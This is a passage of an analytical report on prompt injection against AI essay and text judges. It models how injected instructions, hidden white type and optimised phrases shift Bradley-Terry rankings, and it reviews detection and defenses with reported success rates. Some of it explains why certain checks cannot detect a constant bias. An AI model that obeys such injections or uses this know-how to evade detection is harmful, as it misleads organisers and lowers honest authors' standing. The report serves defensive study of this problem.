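| E | −1.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

If the pass mark is zero, essay C now fails, although its author did nothing and its distances from A, B and D have not changed. Each rival loses less in a larger group, and in a class of 30 the loss would be only 0.07 logits. If the organiser instead sets the zero point with a reference text that contains no injection, the honest essays keep their values and E rises by the full 2 logits.

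Rivals' scores also fall when the organiser skips the model and ranks texts by average win rate, as Raina and colleagues did, because every extra win for one text is a loss for another. Their most effective four-word phrase raised one summary's average win rate by 7 percentage points. Each of the 15 rivals lost only about half a point, because it met the altered summary in one of its 15 pairings.

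Under absolute scoring, the injected text doesn't change the rival essays' scores, because the judge never sees them beside it. An honest essay above a fixed pass mark stays above it, though it can still drop in a ranking.

A fixed scale also limits the gain. An essay worth 9 out of 10 can gain only 1 point, and an essay worth 2 can at most tie with honest essays that earned full marks. The fitted scale has no maximum, so a large enough bias puts the worst essay above the best. The limit on absolute scores can matter in practice. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, the phrase aimed at overall summary quality closed 80% of the gap between the average score and the maximum.

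### An injection that works some of the time

A judge may obey an instruction in some comparisons and ignore it in others. Suppose the injection decides a share q of the verdicts outright, and the judge decides the rest on merit. A text that would have won with probability p now wins with probability

p′ = q + (1 − q)p

The effect is easier to see in odds. If O is the text's odds of winning on merit, p/(1 − p), then its new odds are (O + q)/(1 − q), and its apparent gain in logits is

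ln(1 + q/O) − ln(1 − q)

The gain depends on O, and therefore on the rival. Against a much weaker rival, O is large and the gain approaches −ln(1 − q), which is 0.36 logits when q is 0.3. The gain grows without limit as the rival gets stronger, because the text still wins 30% of the time.

The table shows the results for a text with a true value of −1 and an injection that decides 30% of its verdicts.

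| Rival's value | Win rate on merit | Win rate with injection | Apparent gain in logits | Win rate predicted by the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 56.4% | 0.76 | 63.8% |
| 0 | 26.9% | 48.8% | 0.95 | 51.6% |
| +1 | 11.9% | 38.3% | 1.53 | 28.2% |

The last column arises because the analyst must give the text a single value. If the rivals' values are known and the text meets each rival equally often, the best-fitting value is about 0.07. That value predicts too many wins against the weakest rival and too few against the strongest. This mismatch between the results and the fitted scale is called misfit. A constant bias causes no misfit, because the single value s_i + b predicts every win rate correctly.

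Misfit of this size is hard to detect. In this example, a standard statistical test would need about 125 comparisons with each rival, or 375 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas essays in No More Marking's scheme receive up to 18 AI comparisons. A wider spread of rivals would make detection easier because the apparent gains would differ more.

The choice of pairs can also change how far the injected text rises. A very poor text that would lose every comparison on merit, but whose injection decides 60% of its verdicts, wins 60% of the time against every rival. If the organiser draws pairs at random and the texts have a standard deviation of 2 logits, its fitted value is only about 0.65 logits above the average. If adaptive software keeps pairing it with texts of similar fitted value, it still wins 60% of the time, so the software matches it with better and better rivals and it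 climbs towards the top.

### A text that wins everything

If an injected text wins all its comparisons, no finite value fits best, because a higher value always makes the wins more probable. Maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, therefore gives the text an infinite value. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) explains that the values are finite only if, for every division of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) attributes this condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. An unbeaten text violates it because, when the text forms one group by itself, no item in the other group has beaten it.

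Analysts therefore need an extra assumption to get a finite score. One option is a prior, which is set in advance to reflect how widely the values probably spread and pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. Suppose a text wins all 20 of its comparisons against rivals with a value of 0. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 logit gives it a value of 2.1, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 3.2. Another common fix, adding half a win and half a loss to the record, gives 3.7. All three estimates use the same verdicts, so the size of the text's lead depends on which assumption the analyst chooses.

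An essay without injected text would win all 20 comparisons about 38% of the time if it were 3 logits better than each of its rivals, so an unbeaten record does not prove cheating.

### How large the bias has been

These calculations hold for any size of bias, including zero, so they don't show that injection is a serious problem for a particular judge. Published win rates give some idea of how large the bias is. If a text has an even chance of winning before the injection and a win rate of p after it, the gain is ln(p/(1 − p)) logits.

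By this conversion, the four-word phrases of Raina and colleagues added 0.05 logits for overall summary quality (a win rate of 51.3%) and 0.29 logits for consistency (57.1%). The standard error after 20 comparisons with equal rivals is 0.45 logits, so neither phrase would move a single essay much. The conversion somewhat understates the bias, because the rivals were not all equal. If the summaries' true values had a standard deviation of 1.26 logits, the bias would have to be about 0.4 logits to raise the average win rate to 57.1%.

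Yin and colleagues found rates of 90% or more for many judges, but they always put the instruction in the document that had lost, so these rates correspond to q in the formula above, not to overall win rates. If an injection reverses 90% of defeats and never turns a win into a defeat, a text that would have won half its comparisons now wins 95% of them, which is 2.9 logits. A text that would have lost them all now wins 90%, which is 2.2 logits. The perfect record of the injected documents on Llama-3.3-70B corresponds to no finite value.

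Some newer judges, by contrast, almost never obey the injection. In Subramanian's tests, an injected note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. If q is 0.004, the gain is less than 0.01 logits against an equal rival and about 0.08 against a rival 3 logits better. The third view is correct that comparison can't remove a bias once the judge has it, but such a judge has very little bias to remove.

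### Misfit as a warning sign

An organiser could look for injected texts by checking for strange patterns of wins and losses. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model explains it, by exactly the distance between the two texts on the fitted scale. A reversal is therefore strong evidence of an error when the texts are far apart, but almost meaningless when their values are nearly equal.

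Wins over much better texts are therefore the most useful sign of an injection that works some of the time. Suppose a text with a true value of −1 is compared with five texts that each have a value of 3. On merit, it has a 9% chance of winning at least one comparison, but an injection that decides 30% of verdicts raises that chance to 85%. However, the organiser doesn't know the text's true value, and the extra wins raise its fitted value, which makes each upset look less surprising than it should.

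Another sign is a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Loops can occur by chance, and a judge that picked winners at random would produce them in a quarter of all sets of three texts. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that loops in the two possible directions are equally common. Without an injection, the text at −1 in the table and its rivals at −0.5 and +1 form a loop about 12% of the time, 6% in each direction. With the injection, the total rises to 20%, and the loop in which the text beats the stronger rival but loses to the weaker one becomes more than twice as common as its reverse.

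A completely successful injection has the opposite effect and makes the judging look more consistent. A text that wins every comparison can't be part of a loop, so the injection removes any loops that the text was in before. With 16 texts, each text belongs to 105 of the 560 sets of three. If 4.1% of all sets formed loops before the injection, the expected share would fall to 3.3%.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of model judges with a coefficient based on the number of loops. The coefficient is 1 when there are no loops and 0 when there are as many as possible. The paper acknowledges that such checks cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

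### How often model judges contradict themselves anyway

Misfit is a useful warning only if texts without injections rarely cause it. The published evidence on how often they do varies widely, partly because researchers count contradictions in different ways.

The most relevant results for schools come from Brocai and Becker, who had six models compare 200 essays by tenth-grade pupils. They ran each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. No model produced a measurable share of strict loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Other contradictions were more common. For example, a model might judge A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. That happened in 4% to 14% of sets of three for five of the models and in 29% for the sixth, Gemma-3-4B. Such results are to be expected when a judge can't tell texts of similar quality apart.

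Even in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in human scores, Brocai and Becker found that five models changed 5% to 16% of their verdicts when the order of the essays was swapped, and Gemma-3-4B changed 47%. An organiser who investigated every win by a weaker essay would therefore investigate many essays with no injected text.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found more loops in a different task. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed loops, depending on the judge, but they were unevenly distributed across documents. Across the four criteria tested, between a third and two-thirds of documents had at least one loop, and for one document Mistral Small produced loops in 30% of the possible sets. None of these summaries contained an attack, so many loops in a single document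 are weak evidence of cheating.

Removing the contradictions didn't make the rankings more accurate overall. Gupta and Kumar tried a method that finds the order contradicting the fewest verdicts. Compared with the Bradley-Terry model, it brought the coherence ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for the other two.

Rates were higher for long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between such answers, reports contradictions in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of the answers judged by Qwen2.5-Max were in groups with contradictory preferences. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it counts every answer in such a group, and one contradictory chain of verdicts can connect many answers.

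Some of this misfit may arise because the judge applies several standards at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) combines several Bradley-Terry scales, each with its own ranking of the items. If a judge sometimes rewards argument and sometimes style, an essay with strong ideas and poor prose will win and lose in ways that no single scale predicts. Its record could look like that of an essay with an injection that works only some of the time.

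Pokharel and colleagues offer further but weak evidence for doubting that model verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They had three small models rank homeless households for housing and hospital patients for urgent care. If each new case extends the scale's range by the same amount, the formula implies that loops become rarer as the number of cases grows. They found a roughly constant rate, but their smaller groups were random subsets of the same cases. Drawing three random cases from a random subset is equivalent to drawing three from the full set, so the expected rate would stay constant for any judge.

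### Why robust ranking methods may not help

Statisticians have designed ranking methods that tolerate some corrupted comparisons. Many of these methods assume that the corruption is a small share of the data or comes from a minority of judges. One injected text among 16 can corrupt only 15 of the 120 possible pairs, or 12.5%, but those 15 are all the comparisons that include it.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that ordinary maximum likelihood can estimate the scale accurately even when a small number of comparisons are arbitrarily corrupted. But a scale can be accurate overall and still badly misplace one text. If an injection adds 2 logits to one of 16 texts, that text ends up almost 2 logits too high, but the root-mean-square error across the scale is 0.48 logits, about the same as the random error after 20 comparisons per text.

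Other methods look for bad judges. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) assumes that some judges are faithful and others adversarial. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies malicious voters who know the true scores and can conspire. It shows that a popular ranking method performs poorly even when such voters are a small fraction of the total, and it proposes a method designed to withstand them. That method depends on having enough honest voters, though. When a single judge model obeys an injection, its answers are wrong on the 15 pairs that include the injected text and unaffected on the other 105, and there are no other judges to outvote the wrong answers.

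*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the problem because it allows any pairs to be corrupted. Its adversary is stronger than an essay's author, since it knows all the true values and can add, delete or change comparisons anywhere in the data.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with five items whose strengths are in the ratio 7:14:14:14:21, where an item's strength is e raised to its value in logits. The adversary changes only the comparisons between the first two items and the other three. The results then fit the ratio 14:28:8:8:12 perfectly, which moves the last item to second place. The adversary has raised the first two items by 1.25 logits relative to the rest and, they note, left no evidence of corruption. An injection with a constant bias does the same to a single text.

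They also prove that the true values can be recovered for certain only if, however the items are split into two groups, the clean pairs connecting the groups outnumber the corrupted ones. If one group contains only the injected text, a constant bias corrupts every pair that connects it to the rest, so the condition fails.

An injection that affects only some pairs could satisfy the condition. In a set of 16 where the organiser compares every pair, the true values remain recoverable if the injection changes the results against no more than 7 of the 15 rivals. This assumes the judge compares each pair so many times that the clean win rates are exact. An injection that decides 30% of verdicts against every rival doesn't meet the condition, because it changes all 15 win rates. An analyst who knew the injection worked this way could estimate q from the uneven gains, but the earlier example suggests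 this would take hundreds of comparisons.

For large sets with randomly chosen pairs, Agarwal and colleagues find that the limit on corruption is about a quarter of each item's pairs. The limit is below a half because their adversary can corrupt pairs throughout the data. If the adversary splits the items into two equal groups, about half of each item's pairs link the two groups, and corrupting half of those leaves no uncorrupted majority among them.

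Sparse or uneven designs are easier to attack. In two datasets from earlier research, Agarwal and colleagues found groups of items with so few connections that changing one pair was enough to make the true values unrecoverable. Organisers who judge only a fraction of the possible pairs should check that each group of texts is well connected to the rest, although this wouldn't stop an injection that works against every rival.

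Agarwal and colleagues also provide a method for removing corrupted comparisons, based on a property of the Bradley-Terry model. If the analyst goes round any loop of texts and adds up the log-odds of each winning against the next, the total should be zero. A total far from zero means that at least one of the comparisons is corrupted. For an injected text i and two rivals j and k, a constant bias gives

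(s_i + b − s_j) + (s_j − s_k) + (s_k − s_i − b) = 0

The bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the method cannot detect it. The effect of the unreliable injection in the earlier table does not fully cancel. With the rivals at −0.5 and +1, the total is about −0.77, which is the difference between the two apparent gains.

The method's proven guarantee is also too weak for a school class. Even if the judge compares every pair, the guarantee holds only when at most 1/125, or 0.8%, of each item's pairs are corrupted. In a class of 30, each essay is in 29 pairs, so even one corrupted pair exceeds that limit. In experiments, the method kept errors low at much higher rates of corruption, while the errors of two standard methods grew. But Agarwal and colleagues tested it only at rates up to 25%, and a reliable injection corrupts 100% of the pairs that include its text.

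### A bias that every author shares

Comparison removes a bias that affects all the texts equally, just as it cancels a judge's severity. If every text's score rises by the same amount b, the difference between any two scores stays the same.

Absolute scores are not protected against a bias that all the texts share. Suppose three essays deserve 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a shared bias raises each score by 3 points, up to the maximum of 10. Their scores become 8, 10 and 10, so all three pass a threshold of 8 and the two better essays tie. This could happen without any cheating, for example if every applicant used the same writing assistant and the judge liked its style.

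The bias cancels exactly only if it is the same for every text. If two essays each include an instruction to choose that essay, the judge can't follow both, and the winner may depend on which essay comes first or which instruction is worded more effectively.

A bias doesn't cancel when only some texts have it. If a share f of the texts contain an injection with bias b, and the fitted values sum to zero, each injected text rises by b(1 − f) and each honest text falls by bf. With a bias of 2 logits and injections in 1% of texts, the share found among résumés, each honest text falls by 0.02 logits. If half the texts contain injections, each honest text falls by 1 logit and each injected text rises by 1. Under absolute scoring with a fixed pass mark, the honest texts' scores would stay the same however many others contained injections.

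## Precautions and what each can repair

Fitting a scale cannot correct a bias that the judge applies in every comparison. An organiser therefore has to remove the injection before the judge reads it, make the judge less likely to follow it, or use other judges to detect or outvote the biased judgments.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders is meant to cancel a preference for one position, and it also limits some injections. Suppose an injected instruction makes the judge choose whichever text comes first. The injected text wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, so it averages 50% against every rival. This helps only a text that should win less than half the time. A text that should win 27% of the time gains 1 logit and one that should win 12% gains 2, while one that should win 73% loses 1.

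An organiser who keeps both verdicts, instead of only their average, can also spot this kind of injection, because every verdict on the text reverses when the order changes. Most of the models Brocai and Becker tested reversed only a small share of their verdicts on essays far apart in quality.

Averaging the results from both presentation orders does little against an instruction to choose the text that contains it. When Yin and colleagues ran both orders, many of their judges still chose the injected document in nearly every pair.

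A success rate averaged over both orders can hide which kind of injection produced it. Li, Xu and colleagues report 51.1% for their strongest pairwise attack. An injection that won half the pairs in both positions would give about that figure, but so would one that made the judge pick the same position in both orders of every pair.

Absolute scoring judges one text at a time, so there is no order to swap. Scoring a text several times and averaging the results reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove an increase that the injection causes every time.

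### Adding human comparisons

A reader asked No More Marking whether it had tested its system on pupils who know that an AI is judging them and might write instructions to it. No More Marking replied that this is why people do 10% of the judging. Every script gets two human judgements, so a person can flag any problem, and schools can warn pupils about this. The reply included no test results.

The human verdicts do little to correct the scale. Suppose people would choose an essay 27% of the time against equally good rivals, but an injection makes the model choose it every time. If humans make a share h of the judgments, the essay's pooled win rate is 1 − 0.73h.

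| Human share | Pooled win rate | Fitted value relative to the rivals, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No finite value |
| 10% | 93% | +2.5 |
| 25% | 82% | +1.5 |
| 50% | 63% | +0.6 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.0 |

If people do 10% of the judging, the essay ends up 3.5 logits too high. Even if they did half, it would still be about 1.6 logits too high.

The human share is more useful for exposing the injected essay. With 18 AI comparisons and 2 human ones, the most likely result is that the essay wins every AI comparison and loses both human ones, which happens 53% of the time. It loses at least one human comparison 93% of the time. An honest essay with the same fitted value, about 2.2 logits above its rivals, would lose both human comparisons only 1% of the time, but would lose at least one 19% of the time. Staff who investigated only essays that lost both would miss almost half of such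 injected essays, but investigating every essay that lost at least one would mean checking many honest ones.

The check works best if the organiser first builds a scale from the AI verdicts alone, as No More Marking describes in *Can you find the AI howler?*. In its reply to readers, the company instead describes pooling the human and AI verdicts before comparing them, which pulls the scale slightly towards the human verdicts. Staff also have to take the disagreements seriously. No More Marking has attributed its largest disagreements to human error, so an organiser who has seen the same might too readily blame the teacher when an injected essay causes a large disagreement.

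Teachers can't see an instruction in white type on a white page, so they can't flag it. Their verdict is still useful because it depends only on the visible writing. A visible instruction is easier to catch, but No More Marking reports that teachers take only 27 to 34 seconds per decision, which is little time to read two long essays closely. A scan of a handwritten page has no hidden type, but the model can transcribe handwriting that teachers struggle to read, so the model and the teacher may still not see the same text.

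Human checks can reveal more under absolute scoring. If a teacher gives an essay 4 out of 10 and the model gave it 10, a single reading shows the size of the problem, whereas a comparison shows only a win or a loss. But absolute scoring has no such advantage when the teacher's and model's scores are pooled. Giving the teacher's mark a 10% weight would lower the score only from 10 to 9.4.

### Removing hidden text

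White type works because software can extract text that a reader can't see on the page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several ways of converting PDF files for a model. Tools that read the file's source passed invisible instructions on as ordinary text, but optical character recognition (OCR) on an image of the page did not pick them up.

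An organiser can therefore give the judge only the OCR text, or compare that text with the extracted text and treat any mismatch as a sign of hidden content. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, notes that the comparison depends on OCR quality and can be expensive on a large scale. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) recommends sending mismatches to a person instead of silently deleting the hidden layer, because a mismatch is evidence of tampering.

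Software can also look for signs of concealment in the file, such as tiny type or text placed off the page. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their detector, which used both the file's structure and its text, correctly classified 95.9% of a test set of 973 injected files and 973 closely matched harmless ones. A text-only detector got a perfect score on held-out files, but it relied on accidental features of how the files were made. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results don't establish reliability on real documents or on unfamiliar ways of hiding text.

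Cleaning protects both formats equally because it happens before judging, but it does nothing about visible instructions, optimised phrases or style. Cleaning early matters more for pairwise comparison. If the organiser discovers an injection after absolute scoring, only one text needs a new score. After pairwise judging, the organiser has to discard every comparison that includes the text and fit the scale again, because the text's false wins also lowered its rivals' scores.

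### Detecting instructions in the text

Organisers can't rely on the judge to report an injection. Wanjura and colleagues found that the leading models they tested mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which barely changed its scores, mentioned it in 0.1%.

A separate detector does better. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested PIGuard, a model built to detect prompt injections, on the student answers from their grading experiment. It detected 94% of answers with hand-written instructions, 88% of those with model-refined instructions, and 78% of those with invented examples of graded answers. With PIGuard in place, hand-written instructions raised the score of 7% of answers on Llama-3.1-8B, down from 100%. The 7% figure assumes that every detected answer gets the score it would have had without the injection, which in practice means cleaning or regrading it.

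PIGuard wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of ordinary answers in the test of hand-written instructions, but when injections are rare, even that rate makes a sizable share of its flags false alarms. If 100 essays out of 10,000 contained an injection, PIGuard would catch about 94 of them and also flag about 37 ordinary essays.

Other detectors do much more harm to honest authors. Li, Xu and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model to screen translations for attacks. This reduced the attacks' success rate by 32 percentage points, to 27%, but the detector also rejected a third of the ordinary translations. At that rate, it would reject ten essays in a class of 30 honest students. Perplexity filters rejected more than half of the ordinary translations.

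### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to put markers around the submitted text and tell the judge to treat everything between them as material to assess, never as an instruction. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this on 104 synthetic documents, some of them résumés with injected instructions. Filtering alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while markers alone left none. But the simulated screener looked for commands only outside the markers, so an instruction inside them could not have worked. More informatively, every injection that escaped the filters was visible on the page, where a recruiter might read it.

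Markers did not help the real models that Li, Xu and colleagues tested. The attacks' success rate rose by 1.4 percentage points with markers, by 2.1 with a warning, and by 4.1 when the prompt repeated the task after the submitted text. These increases are small enough to be noise. A stricter format with reserved markers, adapted from a method called StruQ, reduced the success rate by 6.5 points.

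Li, Filippov and colleagues had somewhat more success with warnings. These changed ordinary grades by less than 1%, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most graders other than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hand-written injections still raised the score of 95% of answers on Llama-3.1-8B. The position of the warning may matter. On Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer cut the model's attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, while warnings after the answer cut it by 28% and 32%.

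The original version of StruQ also trains the model to follow instructions only from the operator's part of the prompt. Schools that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't retrain it. Training can also have side effects. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), protected models given two harmless tasks in one prompt usually handled the first normally but often refused the second. If something similar happened to the second essay in a pairwise prompt, running both orders would spread the harm evenly between the two essays, but the verdicts would be less informative. Absolute scoring avoids this risk because each prompt contains only one essay.

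### Rewording the judge's prompt

Small changes to the judge's prompt can have a large effect on how well the judge resists injection. Li, Xu and colleagues used the same kind of injection to test three widely used pairwise templates and a fourth they had optimised to resist attack. The injection imitates a completed answer so that the judge treats what follows as a new task. The table shows how often the judge failed to choose the better translation, averaged over both orders and six translation directions.

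| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.25% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

No template was best for every judge. Arena-Hard was the safest of the four for OpenChat and Llama, but the least safe for Qwen and Mistral. An organiser who adopts a template because it resisted attacks on one model could make another model more vulnerable.

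Li, Xu and colleagues built the optimised template by changing Arena-Hard one component at a time, testing on OpenChat in a single translation direction, and keeping the changes that lowered the attack success rate. The resulting template worked well on the other three judges, but on OpenChat itself it did worse than all three existing templates across the six translation directions. With Mistral as the judge, a combination of injected instructions still succeeded 38% of the time.

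The optimised template includes an instruction for the judge to write its own translation before reading the candidates. Arena-Hard includes the same step, so the step can't fully explain the optimised template's better results. Li, Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the template comparison under absolute scoring, so it is unclear whether wording matters as much there.

### Panels of different models

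A panel of models helps if an injection that works on one model fails on the others. Maloyan and Namiot tested panels of models from different families, using the majority verdict for comparisons and the median for scores. Their strongest attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on Gemma-3-4B alone, but 39.4% on a panel of three, 26.8% on a panel of five and 19.3% on a panel of seven. They didn't report separate results for comparisons and scores.

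Comparison with Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable of the five judges, makes the panels look more effective than they were. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time on Claude 3 Opus alone, so a panel of three was hardly better than the best single judge. Maloyan's thesis also makes filters look worse than they were. It lists a 42.1% attack success rate for three filters combined, but in the original paper that figure is the share of attacks that escaped detection. If those attacks succeeded at the usual 73.8%, the overall success rate would be about 31%, lower than for the panel of three.

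Panels from a single model family helped less, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. These were ordinary errors, and the correlation for injections could be higher or lower.

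Voting also backfires if an injection works on most of the judges. If it succeeded independently on each of seven judges 74% of the time, it would win a majority 92% of the time. Adding weak judges to a strong one can also make an injection more likely to succeed. If an injection succeeded 0.4% of the time on one judge and 60% on each of two others, it would win a majority of the three about 36% of the time, so the organiser would do better to use the strong judge alone.

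An organiser can also reduce the effect of an injection by taking the majority verdict of several judges. Suppose one judge in three always obeys the injection, and the text is 3 logits worse than its rival. If the organiser pools all the verdicts, the text wins 36% of them. If the organiser takes the majority verdict of three judges on each pair, the text wins only 9% of the time. For absolute scores, taking the median similarly limits the influence of a compromised judge. When two judges give an essay 4 and the third gives it 10, the mean is 6 but the median is 4.

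### Checking one format against the other

An organiser can also judge every text in both formats and look for large differences. An instruction to award full marks may have little effect in a comparison, and an instruction to choose one text over another makes little sense when the judge sees only one. A text that ranks near the top in one format and near the bottom in the other is worth a careful human reading.

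But the two formats often disagree about honest texts. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that single scores and pairwise verdicts agreed in only 46% to 61% of cases for eight existing judges, and in 65.5% for a model they had trained to be consistent.

Many of these disagreements are probably unimportant. *TrustJudge*, for example, counts a pair as inconsistent if the two texts have equal scores but the comparison picks a winner, and Yagubyan's judges often picked winners between answers with nearly equal scores. Checking a text's whole record is therefore more useful than checking single pairs. If the formats normally disagree on 45% of pairs, an honest text with 20 comparisons would have about 9 disagreements, while a text that won all 20 but had the lowest single score in the class would have 20.

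None of these three papers tested the method on injections. The method would also miss an injection that works in both formats, as Subramanian's note to the evaluator did on several models. A mismatch shows only that something is wrong, so a person still has to decide which result to believe.

### What the precautions cost

Scoring n texts one at a time takes n judgements, while comparing every pair once takes n(n − 1)/2. For 1,000 essays, that is 1,000 judgements against 499,500. Comparing only a sample of the pairs makes the number manageable, but it still takes more judgements than scoring. The table shows the number of requests to a model for a class of 30, with 20 comparisons per essay.

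| Precaution | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None, one judge | 30 | 300 |
| Both orders | Not applicable | 600 |
| Panel of seven models, one order | 210 | 2,100 |
| Screening each essay with a separate model | 30 extra | 30 extra |
| Checking against the other format | 300 extra | 30 extra |

The judge also has to read two essays for each comparison. With 20 comparisons per essay, each run in both orders, it reads every essay 40 times. Without any more reading, an organiser using absolute scoring could collect five scores for each essay from each of seven models.

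Human time is harder to reduce. Showing each of 30 essays to a teacher twice takes 30 comparisons, or about 15 minutes at No More Marking's reported speed, plus the time to investigate disagreements. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) describes a UK trial in which universities and colleges had to keep a person overseeing any AI marking. The trial's initial results suggest that oversight is harder to arrange than it looks, and that academics may save no time.
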